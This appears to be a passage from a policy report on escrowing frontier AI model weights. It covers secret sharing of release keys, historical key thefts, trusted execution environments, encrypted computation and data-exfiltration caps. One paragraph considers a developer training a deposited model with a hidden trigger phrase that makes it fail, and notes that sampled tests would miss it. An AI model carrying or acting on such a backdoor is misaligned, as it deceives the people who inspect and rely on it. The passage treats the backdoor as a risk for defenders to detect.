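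The developer already has readable weights on many machines, so one more adds fairly little to the risk. The custodian, however, needs to know what the encrypted file contains. A fingerprint of the file can show that the data did not change in transit, but only a test can rule out that a file of the right size could contain an old model or random numbers.

### Moving and storing the file

A courier carries the drive, as the SL5 draft requires for transfers of this size. IANA seals its key media in signed, tamper-evident bags, and only its own trusted staff may carry them between sites. If they lose track of a bag on the way, IANA treats the key inside as compromised and never uses it.

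If each deposit has its own release key, a weight custodian can respond to a missing drive by destroying the key for that deposit, so that nobody can open the file on the drive. The developer then makes a new deposit under a new key. If all deposits shared one release key, the custodian would lose access to all the other models by destroying it.

A thief who copies the drive in transit learns roughly how large the model is and can keep the encrypted file in case the key leaks. A future quantum computer might also break older public-key encryption and expose the file key, which is a reason to use newer kinds designed to resist quantum attacks. Later decryption is less of a danger for weights than for diplomatic cables, because a model loses much of its value to a thief within a few years.

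The custodian can keep the drives switched off in a safe. RAND observes that the usual ways of using a model require it to be online, which limits how far a developer can isolate it. Even the SL5 weight enclave has to let code in and results out. A stored deposit has no users, so nothing needs to leave the safe until release or testing.

Drives fail, so the custodian needs copies in at least two places and has to check them from time to time. It can do this without any key by comparing hashes of the encrypted file. The computer that runs the checks, and anything staff bring in to update it, are then the main technical way into the store. A dishonest employee could also walk out with a drive despite the air gap, but would have only the encrypted file.

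### Creating and guarding the release key

The custodian creates the release key before the deposit, in a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that generates and uses the key internally and normally lets only the public half out. Some of these modules erase their keys if they detect someone opening the case. For the root key, IANA accepts devices certified to level 4 of the American standard FIPS 140-2, the highest level, or to level 3 of its successor, FIPS 140-3. Devices still under review for the newer standard also qualify.

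A mistake or a deliberate backdoor in the module could expose the key, and certification does not rule out either. A thief may not need to extract the key, because the module will use it for anyone who presents the right credentials. IANA therefore requires three of seven crypto officers to insert their smartcards to activate a module that holds the root key. The officers come from organisations unconnected with ICANN or with Verisign, which maintains the root zone, and at least three must stay in the room while the module is active. IANA publishes the PIN for every card, 11223344, in its rules, so the protection comes from control of the cards.

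The module enforces this three-of-seven rule but contains the whole key, so someone who defeats the module needs no officers. IANA has to accept that risk because it uses the key about four times a year. A weight custodian might not need its release key for years, so it can divide the key into shares, hand them out and erase the original from the module. No complete release key then exists anywhere until the holders of the shares meet. The shares also protect the deposit if a saboteur triggers the module's self-erasure.

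### How secret sharing works

The cryptographer Adi Shamir published the standard method in 1979. It uses the fact that two points determine a straight line, three points determine a parabola, and so on. Suppose the custodian wants any three of five shareholders to be able to rebuild a secret number *s*. The module picks two random numbers, *a* and *b*, and forms the polynomial

f(x) = s + ax + bx².

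Shareholder 1 receives f(1), shareholder 2 receives f(2), and so on. The secret is f(0), which nobody receives. With s = 7, a = 3 and b = 2, the five shares are 12, 21, 34, 51 and 72. Any three of them determine the curve and therefore its value at zero. For the first three shareholders the formula is

s = 3f(1) − 3f(2) + f(3) = 36 − 63 + 34 = 7.

Other sets of three use different multipliers and also give 7.

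Suppose a thief has the first two shares, 12 and 21. He can work out that s = f(3) − 27, but he doesn't know f(3). The secret is 7 if f(3) is 34, and 8 if it is 35. In ordinary arithmetic, his two shares would still give him a clue, because they also imply that s = 3 + 2b, so the secret must be odd if b is a whole number.

Real systems remove this clue by dividing every result by a prime number and keeping only the remainder. With the prime 97, the five shares in the example stay the same, and *b* can be any number from 0 to 96. Across those values of *b*, 3 + 2b produces each number in the same range exactly once. Two shares therefore leave all 97 possible secrets equally likely, and no computer, however fast, can narrow them down. A real key needs a far larger prime, at least 256 bits long. For a threshold of *t*, the polynomial has *t* − 1 random coefficients.

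The proof covers only the mathematics, not the equipment. The module that makes the shares briefly holds the complete key, and a compromised module could keep it. When IANA moves temporary shares between sites, it divides them among several people so that no one courier can rebuild the key. It also requires long-term shareholders to prove once a year that they still have their shares. This check detects lost shares but not secretly copied ones.

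Renewing the shares periodically makes it harder to steal the secret by copying them. At each renewal, the custodian adds a new random polynomial whose value at zero is zero, which changes every share but not the secret. A thief can't combine two old shares with one new one, so he has to collect three between renewals, as long as the honest shareholders destroy their old shares each time.

### Dividing the file instead of the key

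If the custodian divides only the key, a thief can still take the entire encrypted file in one theft, but can't read it without the key. The custodian could instead divide the file, or divide both the file and the key. Simply cutting unencrypted weights into five pieces would be a poor choice, because each piece would reveal a fifth of the model and losing any one would ruin the deposit.

Applying Shamir's method to the weights themselves would be secure, but every share would be as large as the model. Five shares of the 1.05-terabyte Mistral model would take up 5.25 terabytes, and at a threshold of three, a release would mean moving more than three terabytes to one place. A more compact method is to encrypt the file and then code it into five pieces of about 0.35 terabytes each, any three of which restore it. The coding keeps the file available if some sites fail and forces a thief to break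 into three sites to get the complete encrypted file, but the secrecy of the weights still depends on the encryption.

Forethought would require two-thirds of the founding members to unlock the weights, which could mean dividing either the key or the weights file among them. An escrow should divide the key first, because a key share fits in an envelope and holders in five countries can bring theirs to a meeting within days. Dividing the file makes a later leak of the key less damaging, but it adds sites to guard and slows release.

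### Choosing the threshold

A low threshold makes theft easier, and a high one makes it easier for a few shareholders to block a legitimate release. Suppose there are five shareholders. Over the life of a deposit, a thief has a 0.1 probability of obtaining each share, and each share has a 0.2 probability of being lost or withheld when the beneficiary needs it. All of these events are independent. These figures are illustrative assumptions, since nobody has data on weight custodians.

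At a threshold of 3, the thief succeeds if he gets three, four or five shares. The probability is

10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ = 0.00856, or about 0.9 per cent.

A release fails if three or more shares are missing. That probability is

10 × 0.2³ × 0.8² + 5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8 + 0.2⁵ = 0.05792, or about 5.8 per cent.

The last column of the table adds a 2 per cent chance that a flaw common to all the devices exposes every share at once.

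| Threshold | Theft of the key | Blocked release | Theft with a common flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 41% | 0.03% | 42% |
| 2 of 5 | 8.1% | 0.7% | 10% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.9% | 5.8% | 2.8% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.05% | 26% | 2.0% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.001% | 67% | 2.0% |

If the devices have no flaw in common, requiring all five shares appears to prevent almost all theft, but it would also block release to the beneficiary two times in three. If they do have a common flaw, requiring five shares instead of three lowers the risk of theft only from 2.8 to 2.0 per cent, while the risk of a blocked release rises from 5.8 to 67 per cent. A custodian in this position would do better to work on the devices than to require more shares.

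The custodian could buy devices from different makers. Thiergart and colleagues require something similar for the links between sites, which must have two encryptors in series from different suppliers. Suppose each of the five shareholders uses a different maker's device, and each maker has an independent 2 per cent chance of a fatal flaw. The chance of losing any given share rises from 10 to 11.8 per cent, but the risk of theft at a threshold of 3 is about 1.4 per cent, half the figure for identical devices. However, five trustworthy makers may be hard to find, and the module that first divides the key remains a single point of failure. The custodian could reduce that danger by encrypting the weights twice, under two keys from different makers' modules.

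The holders of the key shares may not act independently. If three of the five follow the same government and the threshold is three, that government can open the deposit or block its release. An intelligence service could also bribe or coerce several holders. Choosing the holders well may therefore matter more than the exact threshold.

IANA requires three of seven officers to activate a module, but five of seven shares to recover the master key that protects the backups. On the same illustrative assumptions, a three-of-seven rule has a theft risk of 2.6 per cent and a blockage risk of 0.5 per cent, while a five-of-seven rule lowers the theft risk to 0.02 per cent but raises the blockage risk to 15 per cent. IANA can accept the higher blockage risk for recovery because it can always create a new root key if the old one cannot be recovered.

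A weight custodian that loses too many shares can do something similar by asking the developer for a fresh deposit, but only while the developer cooperates. It can't do this after a cutoff, so blockage is a greater risk for an escrow than for IANA. Requiring three of five shares is a reasonable starting point on these numbers, with regular checks so that the custodian discovers missing shares before it needs them.

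### Replacing and destroying old deposits

Each new model needs a new release key and new shares. The custodian should keep the previous deposit until the new one is in place, or the beneficiary could face a cutoff with no deposit available. IANA similarly does not use a new root key until copies are safely stored at every site. ICANN (2026) describes a changeover from 2024 to 2027, with a long period in which both the old and new keys are valid.

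Replacing deposits frequently requires more couriers and more key meetings, and something could leak each time. A custodian could hold fewer meetings by creating several release keys at once, for example ten, and assigning one to each future deposit. The developer needs only the public key to make a deposit, so the holders of the key shares would not have to travel each time. This shortens the deposit lag, but anyone who subverts the single meeting may get ten models.

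To destroy an old deposit, the custodian destroys both the key and the drives. Destroying the key matters more, because it also prevents thieves from decrypting copies they stole earlier. At a threshold of 3, the custodian has to destroy at least three of the five shares, along with any copy of the key in a module or a backup. IANA waits thirty days after retiring a root key, then destroys it at the next ceremony at each site, and forbids keeping an archive copy. Data fragments left on a discarded drive do little harm if they are encrypted and the key no longer exists.

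A custodian that promises a developer that an old deposit is gone can give good evidence of what it destroyed, but very little evidence that no copies remain. Witnesses can watch a machine crush a smartcard, but they can't know that its holder never copied the contents.

### The theft of RSA's seeds

The American security company RSA made SecurID tokens, small devices that display a changing six-digit code for logging in. About 40 million people used them, according to Finextra's *RSA hacked SecurID two factor authentication data leaked*. Each token's codes depend on a secret value called its seed. WIRED's *The Full Story of the Stunning RSA Hack Can Finally Be Told* describes how RSA kept the seeds on one well-protected server that it called the "seed warehouse".

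In March 2011, RSA told its customers in an open letter, which a blog reposted as *APT* (2011), that it had identified an attack in progress but that the intruders had still taken information related to SecurID. RSA said it was confident that this information did not allow a successful direct attack on customers. Finextra's *RSA offers to replace all SecurID tokens following corporate hack attacks* reported that RSA later confirmed that someone had used the information in an attempted attack on the defence contractor Lockheed Martin, and that it offered to replace tokens.

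RSA's seed warehouse closely parallels a weight depository. It held secrets for many customers in one place, and the thieves apparently wanted to reach those customers. RSA also seems not to have maintained the warehouse's air gap. *It's time to tell the whole truth about the RSA hack*, a second-hand retelling, says that the server should have been offline but connected through a firewall every fifteen minutes to issue new seeds. RSA had a business reason for the connection, because customers kept ordering tokens. A weight custodian that promised instant release or frequent testing would give its staff a similar reason to keep its storage connected.

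One advantage of weights over seeds is that their size makes them slower to steal. If each seed is 128 bits long, the seeds for 40 million tokens take up about 640 megabytes, less than a thousandth of the size of the Mistral model. A brief connection may give a thief ample time to copy the seeds but far too little to copy a model.

Whether the thieves used the seeds against defence contractors is still disputed. The US National Security Agency and Lockheed blamed Chinese intelligence, but *Inside the 2011 RSA Breach* notes that former RSA executives now question the link for lack of evidence. RSA had found it fairly easy to trace the intruders inside its own network. As with the seeds, a weight custodian could expect difficulty in finding out what happened to a model after it was stolen.

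### Microsoft's stolen signing key

In June 2023, the US State Department noticed unusual access to its Microsoft-hosted email. The intruders belonged to a group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 and associates with China. They had a key that Microsoft used to sign login tokens, which mail servers use to identify users, so they could forge tokens. Microsoft had intended the key only for consumer accounts, but a flaw in its software let the intruders use forged tokens to open organisations' mailboxes as well.

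The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel that investigated the case, counted 22 organisations and more than 500 people among the victims in its 2024 report. Microsoft had created the key in 2016 and should have retired it in 2021. When the board reported, Microsoft still did not know how or when the group had obtained the key.

A forgotten old key can be as dangerous as a new one, so a custodian needs a fixed date for destroying each release key and a person responsible for it. The reach of the Microsoft key is also a reason to use a separate key for each deposit. If each release key opens only one file, a thief who steals one can't exploit a mistake elsewhere in the system to take every model.

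A customer caught Storm-0558 because the group had to use the stolen key on Microsoft's servers, where each use left a record. But a thief who decrypts a stolen model on his own computers leaves no such record with the custodian or the developer.

### The root-zone ceremonies

No one is publicly known to have stolen the root key since the root zone began using it in 2010. IANA's *Key Signing Ceremonies* lists 62 numbered ceremonies up to August 2026, usually four a year, at two sites in the United States. At a ceremony, the crypto officers activate a module, and the root key signs the working keys for the next three months. The list also shows 19 replacements of officers and recovery shareholders between 2013 and 2025. The scheme has kept working through these changes, as an escrow meant to last for decades would also have to.

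The hardware that protects the keys also has to be replaced. IANA generated a new root key in 2023 but never used it. The modules that protected it had reached the end of their maker's support, so the key would have outlived its hardware, according to *The 2024-2026 Root Zone KSK Rollover* (Wessels and Arends, 2026). The operators moved to another maker's modules and generated a replacement key in 2024. The internet switched to that key on 11 October 2026. Four days later ICANN reported that the change had gone as planned, although it was looking into effects on some systems, according to *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from JPRS, the company that runs Japan's domain registry. A weight custodian would face similar migrations every few years and should choose formats that more than one maker supports.

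Availability nearly failed in a different way during the COVID-19 pandemic, when the officers could not travel. Ceremonies went ahead with remote attendance, and IANA signed nine months of keys in one session in April 2020 and nine more in February 2021. If officers can't attend in time, IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Disaster Recovery and Business Continuity Procedure* (2025) also lets them send in the physical keys to their safe deposit boxes, or lets staff drill the boxes open on film.

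That option makes sense for the internet but would be a serious weakness in an escrow. IANA stores everything needed to activate the modules, including the cards, inside its own facilities. Its three-of-seven rule therefore protects against a few dishonest insiders but not against an operator or government willing to use a drill. A custodian that fears its host state has to keep the shares themselves abroad and accept that a pandemic or a closed border could delay a release.

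Other parts of the model also need changing. IANA commits to holding a ceremony at 30 days' notice, which would have been too slow for the June 2026 cutoff. Filming helps outsiders trust a ceremony, but the SL5 draft bans cameras wherever staff handle protected material, so independent witnesses would have to replace the cameras.

The root zone's good record is also partly due to the key's limited value to a thief. Misusing the key also requires intercepting internet traffic, and a stolen key, unlike stolen weights, loses its value once IANA replaces it. The ceremonies are good evidence that independent people can run a divided-key scheme for sixteen years without losing control or locking themselves out, but much weaker evidence that the scheme would survive an OC5 operation.

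### Idle weights compared with weights in use

No one has measured how much safer an encrypted model in a vault is than a model in use, but the assumptions used for the threshold allow a rough estimate. Suppose a thief has a 10 per cent chance of copying the encrypted file and, independently, a 2.8 per cent chance of getting the key. His chance of getting readable weights is then about 0.3 per cent. Thiergart and colleagues accept that data has to be unencrypted during computation. If a single successful intrusion, also with a 10 per cent chance, is enough to take a model in use, that model is about 35 times more likely to be stolen.

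The ratio depends entirely on the inputs. It would be smaller if an insider could reach both the file and the shareholders. In a keys-only escrow, the beneficiary state already has the encrypted file, so only the divided key protects the weights against that state. The chance of theft is then 2.8 per cent, and the ratio falls to about three and a half. However, a working model faces attempts every day through software that keeps changing, so 10 per cent may understate its risk.

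Even with much less favourable inputs, idle storage is still much safer, because a thief has to defeat two separate defences and has few chances to try. Offline storage under a divided key is probably the best protection available for frontier weights today, but it lasts only until the holders of the key shares reconstruct the key and someone loads the model onto a chip.

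## Testing and running weights without releasing them

A sealed deposit is of little use to a beneficiary state that can't be sure what is in it. To check, someone has to decrypt the weights and run them, which puts them in readable form in the machine's memory. Running the model for a state after a cutoff exposes the weights in the same way, but for much longer and on many more machines.

### Checking that a deposit is genuine

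Testers can check whether a deposit contains the model that the developer sells by sending the same prompts to the deposited copy and to the developer's service, then comparing the answers. If a substitute model would give a noticeably different answer to one prompt in a hundred, the chance that none of 300 randomly chosen prompts would reveal the difference is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. With 500 prompts it is under 1 per cent. The testers have to keep the prompts secret beforehand and finish the comparison before any cutoff ends their access to the developer's service.

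The answers will rarely match word for word, because models usually choose among likely next words partly at random and the developer's service may add hidden instructions or filters. Testers get a cleaner comparison from the probabilities each copy assigns to possible next words.

*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) describes three levels of access for outside testers. At the lowest, testers see only the model's answers. The middle level adds some internal information, such as word probabilities, and the highest gives full access to the weights. A beneficiary's inspectors need only the middle level to compare a deposit with the public service, so they can do it without seeing the weights.

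Hidden sabotage is much harder to find. A developer, or the government it answers to, could train the deposited copy to fail when a prompt contains a rare phrase. If one prompt in a million triggered the flaw, a test of 500 prompts would miss it 99.95 per cent of the time. Inspectors with full access to the weights would be more likely to find it, but more people could then copy the weights. Hurel and colleagues list risks of outside testing, including theft of the model, stolen login details and access that continues after the test ends.

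The least risky time to test the weights is before the developer encrypts them, because the developer already has them in readable form. Inspectors could visit, watch the model run, and then watch the developer encrypt the same file. The custodian would receive a tested deposit without decrypting anything. However, the developer could cheat, because it would control the computer the inspectors were watching. The inspectors could bring their own machine, though the developer would probably insist on destroying its drives before they left.

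Later tests instead check that the custodian's chips and software can still run the deposit. Most of this can be done without the trained weights, using a dummy file from the developer that has the same structure as the model but contains random numbers. The custodian can rehearse an entire release with the dummy, including a meeting where the holders of key shares rebuild a dummy key. A thief who stole the dummy would learn the model's design, which developers also guard, but would not get a working model. With regular rehearsals, the custodian might need to decrypt the real deposit only once, or not at all before a release.

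### Running the model for a whole state

A test can run on one group of chips in a locked room, but a national service needs many such groups, each holding a complete copy of the weights. Moonshot recommends 64 accelerators for Kimi K3, so a hundred groups would use 6,400 accelerators and hold a hundred readable copies.

All this equipment needs people and connections. Technicians replace failed parts, which then leave the building. Operators need some view into the machines to diagnose faults. Users connect from ministries and companies, through accounts that a thief can steal. The software needs security updates, and an attacker could use any update to slip in code that copies the weights. The custodian can leave a sealed store without updates for years, but an unpatched service open to outside users would soon be easy to break into.

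Few custodians could afford to keep thousands of accelerators idle for a cutoff that may never come. A custodian that rents them when the cutoff begins has to load its most sensitive files onto another company's machines, with little time to inspect the machines first. It would do better to reserve a small site of its own and offer a limited service to users such as ministries, hospitals and power companies.

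### After a handover

Weights that are handed over are only as safe as the recipients' sites. Each extra recipient adds to the risk, and a thief can target the least secure one. If ten states receive copies and each copy has an independent 5 per cent chance of leaking, the chance that at least one leaks is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent.

The custodian can inspect recipients' sites in advance and refuse to release the weights to a state whose sites aren't secure enough. Refusing in the middle of a cutoff would look like breaking a promise, so the custodian needs to decide whether a state's sites are adequate before accepting it into the scheme. Even then, it can't prevent a recipient from moving the weights to a cheaper site a year later, or from giving them to a contractor.

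A recipient could also train away the model's safeguards, which would create a second, more dangerous file to guard. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which relatively few examples were enough to remove safeguards.

A custodian could avoid much of this by supplying a state with machines that run the model without releasing the weights. The same machines would protect the custodian's own tests and services.

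### Trusted execution environments

A trusted execution environment (TEE), which RAND recommends at SL4, keeps data encrypted in a computer's main memory and decrypts it only inside a protected area of the processor. The custodian first loads approved software into that area. The processor computes a fingerprint of the software and signs it with a secret key that the manufacturer built in, producing a signed statement called an attestation. The custodian checks the signature and the fingerprint, and sends the key that decrypts the weights only if both are correct. The weights stay encrypted on their way to the AI chip, which decrypts them inside its own protected area.

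Attestation could also help prove that a deposit is genuine. If the developer ran its public service inside TEEs, the chips could sign a fingerprint of the weights they were serving. The custodian could compare this fingerprint with that of the deposited weights and would no longer have to infer a match from sample prompts.

TEEs can run models with little loss of speed. Chrapek and Copik (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, measured a 4 to 8 per cent loss of throughput on NVIDIA's H100 chips, which shrank with larger inputs and batches. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, report losses of 1 to 3 per cent on the newer B200 with careful configuration, and 30 to 40 per cent with standard software. Both work for Confidential.ai, a vendor in this field, but their figures are broadly in line with the independent ones. *EnclaveX*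 (2026) also found a large slowdown on the H200 for short inputs in small batches. Many custodians' tests would fall into this category, but speed hardly matters for them.

Security is the weaker side. Gekker and colleagues write that TEEs were not built to withstand sustained attacks by highly capable adversaries. Even the best installations depend on dozens of components, and a flaw in any of them can expose the weights.

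In 2025, several academic teams demonstrated physical attacks, including Battering RAM and TEE.fail, that defeated protections in Intel's and AMD's processors. The attacks required access to the inside of a server and equipment costing no more than about $1,000. The TEE.fail team also extracted keys used for attestation, so it could make an unprotected machine look like a protected one, including to software that checks NVIDIA's AI chips.

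Despite these results, a TEE still adds real protection at a custodian's site, though much less when the weights are handed over to a recipient state. In a guarded building where two people must always be present, an outsider would struggle to open a server unnoticed, so the TEE mainly protects against remote intruders and the custodian's own administrators. In a recipient state's data centre, the people with the motive to extract the weights also own the building and have as much time with the servers as they like.

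TEEs also make the custodian dependent on the manufacturer. Gekker and colleagues note that the hardware vendor controls the keys behind a TEE by default, and that the industry has no common standard for checking attestations from different makers. NVIDIA, Intel and AMD are all American companies. If a custodian relied on one of their online services to check attestations, an order like the one of June 2026 might stop its machines from starting. The custodian would need a way to check attestations itself, and should rehearse doing so with the outside connection unplugged.

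Firmware updates cause a smaller but more frequent problem. Each update changes the fingerprint that a chip reports, so the custodian has to approve a new value. An impatient operator might approve a value without checking it, and a thief who had tampered with the update would then receive the key.

### A dedicated module for weights

Gekker and colleagues propose replacing the TEE with a secure weight module, a tamper-resistant device that stores the weights and does all the computation that uses them. It resembles the hardware security modules that protect cryptographic keys, except that it contains a powerful AI chip.

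The device would have no operating system and no general-purpose instructions. It would accept prompts and return answers, with no command for reading the weights. The weights would sit in a memory that can be written only once. A separate memory would hold prompts, intermediate results and answers, and the fixed connections between the two memories couldn't carry weights across. An independent monitor would check that the chip was performing only valid operations. The enclosure would erase its contents if it detected an intrusion. Engineers could check such a device more thoroughly than an ordinary AI chip, because it would do far fewer things.

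The complete module is not yet on sale, and Gekker and colleagues think it is probably several years from production. They report estimates from leading firms that tamper resistance against the most capable states would take between eighteen months and four years to develop. To be practical, the module should lose less than 10 per cent of performance, though they expect the design of the AI chip to be a bigger obstacle than the security features.

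Frontier models are too large for one chip, so a custodian would have to spread the weights over many modules and give the connections between them the same protection as the modules. The proposed chip is also built for transformers, the design behind today's language models, so a custodian that had bought modules for one generation of models might be unable to run the next on them.

If the module worked as intended, it would help most with handovers, because the recipient could keep it without being able to copy the weights inside. But a hostile owner could spend years trying, and would need to open only one module. It would be safer to try the first modules at the custodian's own site, where an attacker would also have to get past guards. In either location, a customer could still train an imitation on the model's answers.

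### Computing on divided or encrypted weights

Secure multi-party computation extends secret sharing from storage to use. Three custodians in three countries could each hold one share of the weights. Their computers would exchange masked intermediate results and jointly produce the model's answer, without any custodian seeing the weights. Even while the model was running, a thief would have to break into more than one site.

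The security of this method depends on who runs the computers. *Good-Enough LLM Obfuscation (GELO)* (2026) notes that the method assumes the operators are separate, independent and do not collude. Many of the faster systems also assume that each operator follows the rules, even if it tries to learn what it can. A state that had taken over one site could break those rules, so an escrow would need stronger versions, which are slower.

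Even the weaker versions are very slow. *From Models to Services* (2026) describes PUMA, a system in which three parties ran a 7-billion-parameter model and took about five minutes to produce each token (a word or part of a word). At that rate, a 300-token answer would take 25 hours. The 1.05-trillion-parameter Mistral model is 150 times larger, and if the time grew in proportion, each token would take twelve and a half hours. A test of 500 prompts with one-token answers would then take more than eight months.

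The computers also exchange a lot of data. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) cites about 285 gigabytes for one system, Iron, and 60 for another, BOLT. A custodian could not combine that with a tight limit on outgoing data, because 285 gigabytes would take about 26 days to send at one megabit per second. With a faster link, a thief could hide stolen data in the traffic.

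Adding custodians slows responses further. In tests on small neural networks, *Federated Inference* (2026) found that going from two parties to five raised the response time from under a second to several seconds, excluding network delay. Speeds are improving, but not by as much as required. The two-server system in *FuseFSS* (Ma, Li and Schmid, 2026) is 1.24 to 1.5 times faster than the best earlier one of its kind. By default, it also treats the weights as public, because it is meant to hide the customer's question.

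Homomorphic encryption has the same mismatch with escrow. It lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers and produce an encrypted result that only the key holder can read. In principle, the custodian could encrypt the weights this way and run them on machines it didn't trust. But in most systems for language models, the server holds the weights in readable form, and the encryption protects only the prompt and the answer. A thief who broke into such a server could take the whole model.

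These systems are much slower than unencrypted computation. *Cerium* (Jayashankar, Kim and colleagues, 2025) took 241 seconds to process an encrypted prompt of 128 tokens with the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on one B200 chip. The same chip took 0.02 seconds without encryption, about 12,000 times faster. Using eight chips reduced the encrypted time to 43 seconds. In the form that encrypted computation requires, the model's weights filled 112 terabytes before the team compressed them to just under one terabyte.

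Producing the answer takes longer still, because the model repeats much of the work for every token. *Cachemir* (Yu, Soto and colleagues, 2026) reports just under 100 seconds per token for the same Llama model. *Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding* (Kanpak and Unat, 2026) reports a measured 544 seconds per token for GPT-2 small, a tiny 2019 model, when the server had to choose each token without the customer's help.

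Encrypting the weights too would add to these times, because multiplying two encrypted numbers takes longer than multiplying an encrypted number by a readable one. Someone would also have to hold the decryption key to read the answers, and the same key would decrypt the weights. Homomorphic encryption may one day let a beneficiary state use a custodian's service without revealing its questions, but it is not a practical way to protect the weights of a frontier model in 2026.

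### Splitting a model between custodians

Splitting the model itself between parties takes less computation. In *Scaling Shared Model Governance via Model Splitting* (Martic, Leike and colleagues, 2018), one party holds a neural network's first layer and another holds the rest. The first party runs its layer on the input and sends the result to the second, which finishes the calculation. Neither can use the model alone, and it runs at nearly full speed because the method uses no encryption.

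A thief with most of a model may be able to retrain the missing part. To measure how hard this is, Martic and colleagues trained a network, replaced one of its layers with random numbers, and counted how much training it took to restore the original performance. With two image-recognition networks, full recovery took about 40 per cent as much training as the original. Partial recovery often took much less. Networks trained by trial and error to play games were harder to repair, because the damaged network could no longer generate the experience it needed to learn from. The number of missing parameters made very little difference to how hard recovery was.

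The team called splitting promising but warned that 40 per cent was only an upper limit, because faster ways of retraining probably existed. An attacker might also have recorded the signals passed between the parts, which would make the missing part easier to imitate. However, the team assumed that the attacker had all the original training data, which a thief who robbed a custodian would usually lack.

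For a frontier model that cost $500 million to train, 40 per cent would be $200 million. A criminal gang could not pay that, but it is well within the billion-dollar budget RAND assigns to a top-priority state operation. The comparison is uncertain because a result from small image networks in 2018 may not hold for a modern language model.

Later work has combined splitting with protected hardware. *Towards Confidential and Efficient LLM Inference with Dual Privacy Protection* (2025) puts a language model's first layer, which turns words into numbers, inside a TEE on the customer's side and leaves the remaining layers on ordinary servers. This took 29 per cent longer than the same split without protection for a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, and 38 per cent longer for an 8-billion-parameter one. The protected layer holds only about 1.9 per cent of the smaller model's parameters. The experiment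 measured speed, and doesn't show how much it would cost a thief with the other 98 per cent to rebuild that layer.

A custodian could still split the model between parties as an extra obstacle to theft, with each part inside its own TEE, but should not rely on splitting as the main obstacle. Any party can also stop the model by switching off its part, so a beneficiary would have to trust all of them to keep working during a cutoff.

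### Limiting outgoing data

A hardware cap on outgoing data, like the one in the SL5 draft, still works when an intruder controls the computers behind it. At one megabit per second, the intruder would need about 97 days to copy out the 1.05-terabyte Mistral model.

The same cap also limits how many users the service can handle at once. Suppose each user receives 50 tokens per second at four bytes per token, which is 1,600 bits per second. The table shows how many users a link can serve at once and how long a thief would need to steal the weights using the whole link.

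| Cap on outgoing data | Users served at once | Time to extract 1.05 terabytes | Time if the thief halves the file |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 kilobits per second | about 60 | 2 years 8 months | 1 year 4 months |
| 1 megabit per second | 625 | 97 days | 49 days |
| 2 megabits per second | 1,250 | 49 days | 24 days |
| 160 megabits per second | 100,000 | 15 hours | 7 hours |
| 1 gigabit per second | 625,000 | 2 hours 20 minutes | 1 hour 10 minutes |

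A thief who used the whole link would cut off the users and give himself away. If he used a tenth of it to stay hidden, the theft would take ten times as long as the table shows. With a cap of one megabit per second, that would be more than two and a half years, by which time the model might no longer be worth stealing. With a cap of 160 megabits per second, it would be only six days. A cap low enough to protect the weights is therefore possible for a service for a few hundred officials, but not for one that serves a whole population.

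A thief could realistically halve the size of the file. Engineers often reduce weights from eight bits each to four, usually with a modest loss of quality, and a thief might accept a worse model to get it sooner. A thief who had already stolen an earlier version might need only the differences between the two, which could be much smaller. The custodian should therefore base the cap on outgoing data on the smallest useful version of the model, and apply it to the combined traffic on all outgoing links.

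Tests can have a much stricter output limit because they produce so little data. Ten thousand answers of 1,000 tokens each come to about 40 megabytes. If the custodian allowed each test a fixed total of 100 megabytes, a thief who used the full amount every time would need 10,500 tests to get the whole file. A fixed total is better than a cap on speed because a test that runs longer than planned still can't send out more data. Staff could also print a summary of the results and let nothing digital leave the room.

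A cap on the data leaving the site can't protect a key, because a key is short enough to fit under the cap. The custodian should therefore keep the long-term release key off the machines that run the model, and give them only a temporary key that can't decrypt anything outside the site.

A cap also can't stop someone from carrying the weights out by hand. Preventing that calls for searches at the door, machines without usable ports, and a rule that no storage device leaves intact, even inside a broken server sent for repair.

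### Storage, tests and service compared

How exposed the weights are depends on how many readable copies exist and for how long. The table assumes two eight-hour tests a year on one copy, and a year-round service with a hundred copies.

| | Storage only | Periodic tests | Continuous service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readable copies | None after sealing | One, during tests | 100, all year |
| Copies multiplied by hours, per year | 0 | 16 | 876,000 |
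| Link to outside users | None | None | Permanent |
| People near readable weights | None | A small, escorted team | Technicians and operators on every shift |
| Software updates | Almost none | Between tests, with time to check them | Frequent and sometimes urgent |
| Most likely theft | The drive and enough key shares | A copy made during a test | Remote intrusion, a bad update or an insider |

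These figures do not mean that a continuous service is 55,000 times more dangerous than two tests a year. The hundred copies run the same software, so one flaw may expose all of them, and a thief needs only one copy. Time matters more than the number of copies, because an intruder can explore a service for months but has only eight hours during a test, on a machine with no outside connection and with witnesses in the room. To steal the weights during a test, he would have to prepare in advance, for example by tampering with the test equipment before it arrived.

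Even so, tests may account for most of the risk to a deposit that is otherwise kept offline. In the earlier illustrative estimate, a thief had about a 0.3 per cent chance of stealing readable weights from storage. If the tests over a deposit's life added a 1 per cent chance, they would account for more than three-quarters of the total. A custodian would then reduce the risk more by skipping one unnecessary test than by adding more security to storage. This favours a single thorough check before sealing, followed by rehearsals with dummy weights.

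The custodian can also wait for a cutoff before starting the continuous service. During an interruption like the eighteen-day one in June 2026, it could serve 1,250 people at once through a two-megabit link. A thief who took over the entire link on the first day and halved the file's size would still need 24 days to copy it. If the cutoff lasted a year, the thief would have time to finish, and the custodian would be running a permanent service about as exposed to theft as a developer's.

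## Staff, insiders and the record of international bodies

Drives, keys and capped links need staff to check seals, approve firmware updates and decide whether alarms are real. A foreign intelligence service may find it easier to recruit one of these people than to defeat the equipment. States that hold nuclear weapons and intelligence secrets have spent decades learning to manage this danger, with mixed results. An international custodian would have to manage it as well as they do, without the powers of a state.

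### How states control insiders

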